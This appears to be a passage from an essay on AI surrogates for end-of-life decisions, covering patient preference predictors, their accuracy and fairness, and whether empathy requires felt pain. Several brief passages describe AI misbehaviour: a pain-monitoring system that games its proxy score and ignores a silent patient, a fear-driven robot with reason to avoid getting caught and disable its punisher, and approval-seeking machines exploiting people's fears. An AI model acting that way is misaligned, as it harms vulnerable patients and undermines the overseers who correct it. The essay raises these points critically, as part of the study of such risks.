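One reason for the errors may be that relatives' priorities differ from patients'. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* compared 218 patients with members of their families. Independence in daily life was a priority for 88 per cent of the patients but only 65 per cent of the relatives. Not being a burden was a priority for 75 per cent of the patients and 59 per cent of the relatives, while living longer mattered to 37 per cent of the patients and 52 per cent of the relatives. A husband who followed his own priorities might therefore ask for treatment that his wife would have refused.

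People sometimes set a patient's wishes aside even when they know them. According to *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), in Psychiatric News, Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 people about an unconscious 85-year-old with a sudden, severe illness. When the patient had dementia, 21.5 per cent favoured life-sustaining treatment, compared with 39.8 per cent otherwise. Dementia lowered support by 18.6 percentage points even when the patient had left a directive asking for the treatment. People who would want such treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it. NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* summarises an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which people tended to override requests for life-extending treatment from patients with dementia and requests for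 comfort care from patients without it.

Patients' own answers also change, so no surrogate, human or machine, could match them perfectly. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make such decisions for them by working through a series of medical scenarios, and nine revised at least one stated preference as they did so.

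How accurate a surrogate needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient would want a treatment, $a$ the harm of treating someone who would have refused, and $b$ the harm of not treating someone who would have accepted. Treating then does less expected harm than not treating if

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If wrongly letting a patient die is four times as bad as wrongly treating them, doctors should treat whenever $p$, the probability that the patient would want treatment, is above 20 per cent. A daughter who is 70 per cent sure that her father would refuse leaves a 30 per cent chance that he would want treatment, which gives doctors a good reason to treat him. She can be a useful surrogate even with a rather inaccurate model of his wishes, provided that she knows how unsure she is. The formula depends on how bad each mistake would be, and people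 will disagree about that.

### Predicting a patient's choice

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, which they called a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and the treatment they would want in various situations. A program would then use patterns in the answers to estimate what an unconscious patient would choose, given facts such as the patient's age, religion and education.

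Critics objected that treating a woman as most women of her age would want does not respect her as an individual. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a personalised version, a language model trained further on material by or about the patient, such as emails, interviews, questionnaires and health records. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the proposal in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They want surrogates and doctors to treat the prediction as one source of information among several. For patients with no surrogate, like the silent cancer patient, it might be the only information about what they would want.

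The best test so far used ordinary machine learning, not a language model. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, a second used information that health records would probably contain, and a third added details of the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent.

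The program's result was hardly better than the usual figure for surrogates. But the program, which has no feelings and learned from other people's answers, did better than partners who had shared a life with the person and knew what pain and fear are like. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that felt experience is what makes a good surrogate.

The two sources might be more useful together. Suppose a daughter is right 68 per cent of the time, a predictor is right 70.6 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, the probability that it is correct is

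$$\frac{0.68 \times 0.706}{0.68 \times 0.706 + 0.32 \times 0.294} \approx 0.84.$$

When they disagree, which would happen in about 43 per cent of cases, the predictor is right only 53 per cent of the time, so the doctors would mainly learn that they should keep looking for evidence. In practice, some of the mistakes would coincide because unusual wishes are hard for anyone to predict, so an agreed prediction would be right less than 84 per cent of the time.

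Results for language models are more mixed. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, the now outdated GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5 per cent of choices between treatments that differed in survival, limits on health and cost. But the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from the answers of real people who had had cancer. A team in Singapore that includes Earp is developing a prototype. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7 per cent agreement between an early version and its users. If users saw the suggestion before saying whether they agreed, some may have accepted a choice they would not have made unprompted.

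Showing a model a few of someone's past decisions may not be enough. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models saw 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney, then tried to predict that person's other decisions. The examples hardly improved their predictions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions correctly predicted about 82 per cent of the others, or 76 per cent when people could also say that they were undecided. The language models therefore failed to use information that the examples contained.

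An average can also hide poor results for some patients. Suppose that a majority group makes up four-fifths of patients, and a predictor is right for 75 per cent of them but for only half of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 70 per cent, although it does no better than a coin toss for the minority. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often leave out the wishes of marginalised patients. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than White patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of long-standing mistrust. A predictor trained on those orders could wrongly predict that a patient who mistrusts doctors wants to live as long as possible.

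*Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) notes that no clinic had adopted such a predictor in the 18 years since the first proposal. Belanger (2025), in *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, found no hospital using an AI surrogate, though the researcher Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad had begun work towards a trial in the United States.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A year before Starke's team published its predictor, Starke and Jox (2024) argued in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that even a perfectly accurate predictor would not fully respect a patient's autonomy. A prediction can be right by luck, but they think respecting someone means understanding and applying that person's reasons, which takes a rich knowledge of the person's life. They add that only another autonomous being, with consciousness and free will, can fully respect a person's autonomy.

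In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) distinguishes two aims of a personalised predictor. Its answer should match what the patient would have chosen, and it should rest on the patient's own values. Suppose people who order Chinese takeaways and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. A model that found both habits in a patient's records might correctly predict that he would refuse it, but neither habit is a reason to withhold it.

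Marchegiani then argues that if the patient's emails and messages reveal what he would want, his family and doctors should read them, and if they don't, the language model will fall back on what people in general say, in a style that sounds like him. Either way, further training strips out the context of his remarks. He might have written "just shoot me if I end up like that" as a joke to a friend after a bad film, or as a considered view the week his mother died. Marchegiani prefers a program that searches the patient's records for relevant remarks and shows them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

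Earp and colleagues reply that knowing what someone wants is useful even without knowing why. If a family knows that a grandfather would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery, they can respect his wish without understanding it. A language model can also suggest reasons for a patient's wish, which people can then check. It might cite a 1990 email in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father had been after a stroke.

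Considering the reasons behind a person's past wishes shows respect, and it also helps us judge more accurately which new cases those wishes cover. Suppose the silent patient once wrote in a letter that she would not want what her sister went through, meaning months on a ventilator with no hope of going home. A predictor that had learned only that she refuses aggressive treatment would predict that she would refuse chemotherapy. Someone who had read the letter would see that it gives little evidence about whether she would refuse a treatment that might let her go home for years.

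Marchegiani's dilemma is less clear-cut than it looks, because evidence is often scattered. The patient's letters might never mention treatment but contain hundreds of small signs of how she felt about risk, dependence and her family. It would be hard to present these usefully through a search, whereas a model could combine them, as an old friend would, though nobody could easily check how it had done so. The two methods can also work together. A search can find the most relevant remarks, and a model can draw a tentative conclusion from them that her doctors can compare with the originals.

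Predictors are nearly impossible to test on the patients who need them, because nobody can ask those patients afterwards whether the prediction was right. Earp and colleagues suggest testing them on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing that ability. They also mention Ballantyne and Style's proposal for avoiding the problem, in which the program would draft a person's advance directive while that person was well enough to correct it.

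Most of these objections have little to do with whether the predictor has ever felt pain. They would apply equally to a stranger who had suffered greatly but knew the patient only from a form. Starke and Jox's last condition does require consciousness, but it concerns who can respect a patient. A machine that didn't meet it could still predict the patient's wishes correctly.

### Accuracy without concern

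Knowing a patient's wishes does not ensure that anyone acts on them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences about end-of-life care matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2 per cent of the time. Some mismatches presumably arose because nobody had asked or because a busy doctor forgot, but a surrogate could also know exactly what a patient wants and not care.

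Psychopathy, a personality disorder whose features include callousness and a lack of remorse, comes close to isolating this problem. *The social and personality neuroscience of empathy for pain and touch* (Bufalari and Ionta, 2013) cites evidence that people with psychopathy are at least as good as others at working out what someone thinks and feels, which is cognitive empathy. They lack the emotional reaction and the sympathy, so their affective empathy is weak.

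Like the torturer, these people have felt pain and can read others accurately, but still do not care. Even an unusually strong bodily response to other people's pain may not be enough to make someone care. Bufalari and Ionta mention a study in which healthy people who scored high on a scale of such traits responded more strongly to others' pain in the brain systems for sensation and movement. Making a machine able to feel pain would therefore probably not be enough to make it care.

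Christov-Moore and others have compared machines that recognise emotions without feeling any to sociopaths. The comparison is apt in that both could use an accurate model of someone's fears to exploit that person, but it may mislead about motives. A man with psychopathy has appetites and ambitions, and with no sympathy to restrain him he may hurt anyone who gets in the way. A machine's aims depend on its training. If training has given it the aim of helping patients, it doesn't need sympathy to hold back some other aim. Its skill at reading people becomes dangerous if it has instead been given the aim of winning approval or keeping customers.

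### Felt concern and trained objectives

Developers can give a machine an objective, such as reducing patients' pain, without giving it feelings. Whether such an objective can replace concern depends on how the machine behaves in situations its developers did not foresee.

Imagine a system that looks after people with chronic pain at home. They enter a pain score on a tablet each evening, and developers have trained the system to keep the average score low. One woman's hands become so stiff that she can no longer use the tablet. Her scores had been high, so the average falls when she stops sending them, and the system does nothing. A nurse who cared about her would wonder why she had stopped reporting and phone her.

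The system fails here because of what its objective measures. Suppose that it aimed instead to maximise

$$E[W \mid e],$$

the welfare $W$ that it expects its patients to have, given all its evidence $e$. The woman's silence would then count as evidence, and since people in severe pain often stop doing things, it might be a reason to call. No feeling is necessary for that inference. The difficulty is that developers cannot observe $W$. They have to train the system on scores, ratings or examples, and it may learn a bad proxy, as in Véliz's vaccination example.

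Felt concern has an advantage here. Someone who cares about a patient cares about her rather than any particular measurement, so when a measurement stops making sense, they look for another. A machine could in principle have an equally open-ended aim, and nothing in the arguments so far shows that it would have to feel anything to have one. But training does not guarantee such an aim. Good behaviour in familiar cases is weak evidence of it, because a system that pursued only the scores would have behaved equally well until the woman stopped using her tablet.

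Concern for others is also biased in predictable ways. Bufalari and Ionta describe football fans whose sympathy for a fan of their own team predicted whether they would make a sacrifice to reduce his pain, while a low opinion of a rival fan predicted that they would not help him. People's brains and bodies respond less to the pain of someone of another race, and people feel less empathy for someone who caught HIV from drug use than for someone who caught it from a blood transfusion. In one experiment, seeing an unfair person in pain reduced activity in brain areas linked to empathy and increased it in areas linked to reward. An objective that gave every patient equal weight would avoid these biases, though a model could still learn others from its data.

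The trained objective is therefore most likely to fail a patient whose scores no longer reflect how she is, while the caring nurse is most likely to fail one whose distress is hard to see or whom the nurse dislikes. A patient who cannot speak or signal has no scores and shows little distress, so either could fail her.

### Machines that could be hurt

Some researchers think machines should have something at stake themselves. In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed robots that would have to keep their internal conditions within safe limits, much as a living body regulates its temperature and blood sugar. Soft materials with many sensors would let a robot detect damage to itself. Man and Damasio suggested that such a robot might develop an equivalent of feelings, which would give it motives of its own and a way to judge its actions.

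In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues extended the idea to empathy. They argued that researchers had concentrated on machines that recognise and display emotions and had neglected affect, and that this was likely to make machines antisocial. In their view, a machine must itself be vulnerable to harm before it can be fully empathic, and people will be safe from powerful machines only if those machines are fully empathic.

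*In defense of artificial suffering*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, goes further and recommends more research into machines that can suffer, for three reasons. Suffering might be essential for human-like ethics in a machine. It might close the "retribution gap", which opens when a machine does serious harm and people want to punish someone but no human deserves it. It might also help people control a very powerful machine.

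The last two reasons concern punishment more than understanding. A robot that behaves well because it fears being hurt has a reason to avoid getting caught and, if it is capable enough, to disable whatever hurts it. A carer who was kind only out of this sort of prudence would be a poor choice for a patient who cannot complain.

The first reason is closer to the argument about understanding, but psychopathy and torture count against it. Vulnerability might even compete with concern for others. Unlike an unfeeling robot, a rescue robot that dreads overheating would have a motive to stay out of a burning house. People do extend concern from themselves to others, but probably partly because of inherited dispositions and years of being cared for. A machine would need some substitute for these in addition to pain.

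A machine's pain may also be unlike a person's. A robot that has to protect its battery and joints might develop an unpleasant state when its charge runs low. Even if that state were unpleasant in the same way as nausea, the robot would still have to learn from people's reports how bad nausea is, what makes it worse and what people would endure it for. It might also project its own experience onto patients and assume that they mind most about whatever feels most like low charge.

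Deliberately creating a being that suffers may be morally wrong even if the suffering makes it more useful. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global ban on research that aims at or risks creating conscious machines. According to *The problem of artificial suffering* (Mlsbt, 2021), he thinks people have a duty to minimise the risk of an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a vast increase in suffering among conscious machines. Because developers can copy software easily, one design mistake could produce millions of sufferers. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that suffering on an astronomical scale is comparable to human extinction in severity and probability.

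The proposal therefore has a drawback whether or not the robot's states feel bad. If they feel like nothing, the robot merely has an additional objective about its own body, and any improvement in its behaviour would show that feeling was unnecessary. If they do feel bad, its developers have made something that suffers in order to get a better carer. The developers might not know which is the case. In *Digital Suffering*, Saad (2023) outlines a strategy, developed with Adam Bradley, for preventing suffering in digital minds. Its first step is to find a way to learn what such minds experience.

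### Asking people, and where it fails

A machine that acts for a competent adult can usually ask what the adult wants. If a man says his back hurts too much for the stairs, a care robot can fetch his book without knowing what backache is like or predicting how he would rate the pain. Asking also corrects the machine's mistakes about people whose lives differ from most in its training data.

A machine that asks people what they want must still know when a decision matters enough to interrupt them and which facts they need before they answer. A woman deciding whether to start dialysis may expect a misery that most patients do not report, so simply recording her first answer would serve her badly. Once she has the facts, the machine must give her answer proper weight. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a small pilot study, found that language models for clinical use differ in how much their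 advice changes when patients state their preferences.

Infants can't say what they want or how much pain they are in. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that surrogates should decide the same way. The question has no answer for a newborn, who has never been able to decide anything, so her parents and doctors have to decide based on her best interests. To estimate a baby's pain, nurses commonly score her facial expression, leg movements, activity, crying and how easily she can be comforted.

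Doctors' own experience of pain has not reliably led them to protect babies from it. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors, who had presumably felt pain themselves, doubted that babies feel it as adults do. Trials helped to change this practice by showing that babies given stronger pain relief had smaller stress reactions and fewer complications. A learner without feelings could use such evidence, but it could not check its estimates against babies' own reports, because there are none. If it learned from nurses' pain scores, it would repeat any mistake that nurses generally make.

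Advanced dementia raises a different problem, because the patient once had clear wishes and may now seem to want something else. Suppose a woman wrote that she would refuse antibiotics if she no longer recognised her children. She no longer recognises them, but she hums along to the radio and enjoys her food, and now she has pneumonia. A machine acting for her would let her die if it followed her directive and treat her if it went by her apparent enjoyment. More accurate predictions would not settle which it should do, since it may already be right about both her earlier wishes and her present enjoyment.

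Her pain is easier to assess. Carers can watch her breathing, face and posture, listen for moaning and see whether comforting her helps. These signs are ambiguous, because someone may also cry out from fear or boredom. Doctors can sometimes find out whether pain is the cause by giving a mild painkiller and seeing whether she settles, though sedation can also make a patient look comfortable. A machine could learn from the results of many such trials without having felt pain or fear.

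People who understate their pain are easy to miss because they do answer when asked about it. A man may tell the nurse that he is fine because he wants to go home, or because he was brought up not to complain. The Japanese patients' wish not to be a burden suggests another motive. A machine that took every answer at face value would undertreat such people. To avoid this, it could look for other evidence, such as whether a patient has stopped sleeping through the night or walking to the shop.

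Overruling what people say about their pain is risky, however, because professionals already often rate it too low. One safeguard would be to let other evidence raise the estimate of a person's pain above their own rating but never lower it. Some patients would then get painkillers they do not need, which is a real danger when the drugs are addictive. The machine could reduce that danger by telling the man what it had noticed and asking him again.

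### Decisions reserved for people

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that people should still make some decisions themselves even if developers overcame all these problems and built a machine that reasoned about patients as well as the best doctors do. Semler holds this view even though he also thinks that a machine without consciousness could be a genuine moral agent.

Semler argues that there is sometimes a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one as the decision-maker, because some decisions require more than moral agency. Humans can be harmed and wronged, and they feel emotions, while a machine without consciousness has at most states that play a similar role to emotions and cannot be harmed or wronged. Semler holds that these differences matter in cases that involve relationships and some forms of responsibility. The opposing view, called Indifference,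 is that there is never a reason for such a preference. It has some appeal, since it shouldn't matter which of two equally competent doctors decides, and preferring a human merely for being human looks like prejudice.

It may matter who makes some decisions, such as a family's decision to stop a father's treatment. His son may want the decision made by people who loved his father and will miss him, even if a machine would have decided the same way. If the decision proves to be a mistake, the son may also want someone to feel remorse for it. A machine could admit the error, explain it and avoid repeating it, but it could not feel remorse. By contrast, few people would insist that a human adjust the dose of a drip every few minutes through the night.

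Semler's argument is a reason to let the machine advise and a person decide, even when the machine's advice is excellent. It does not support the second premise, that an accurate model requires knowing what suffering is like, because Semler does not claim that human agents make better moral decisions or have more justification for making them.

Starke and Jox doubt that this division would last. They argue that once people know a predictor is more accurate than relatives, relatives will hardly be able to disregard it, and its prediction will in effect become the decision. Distressed families and tired doctors may also be glad to hand over the responsibility. The silent patient's doctors could guard against this by writing down what they would do, and why, before they see the machine's advice. If the advice differed from their own plan, they would have to find out why, and one of them would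 still have to sign the order.
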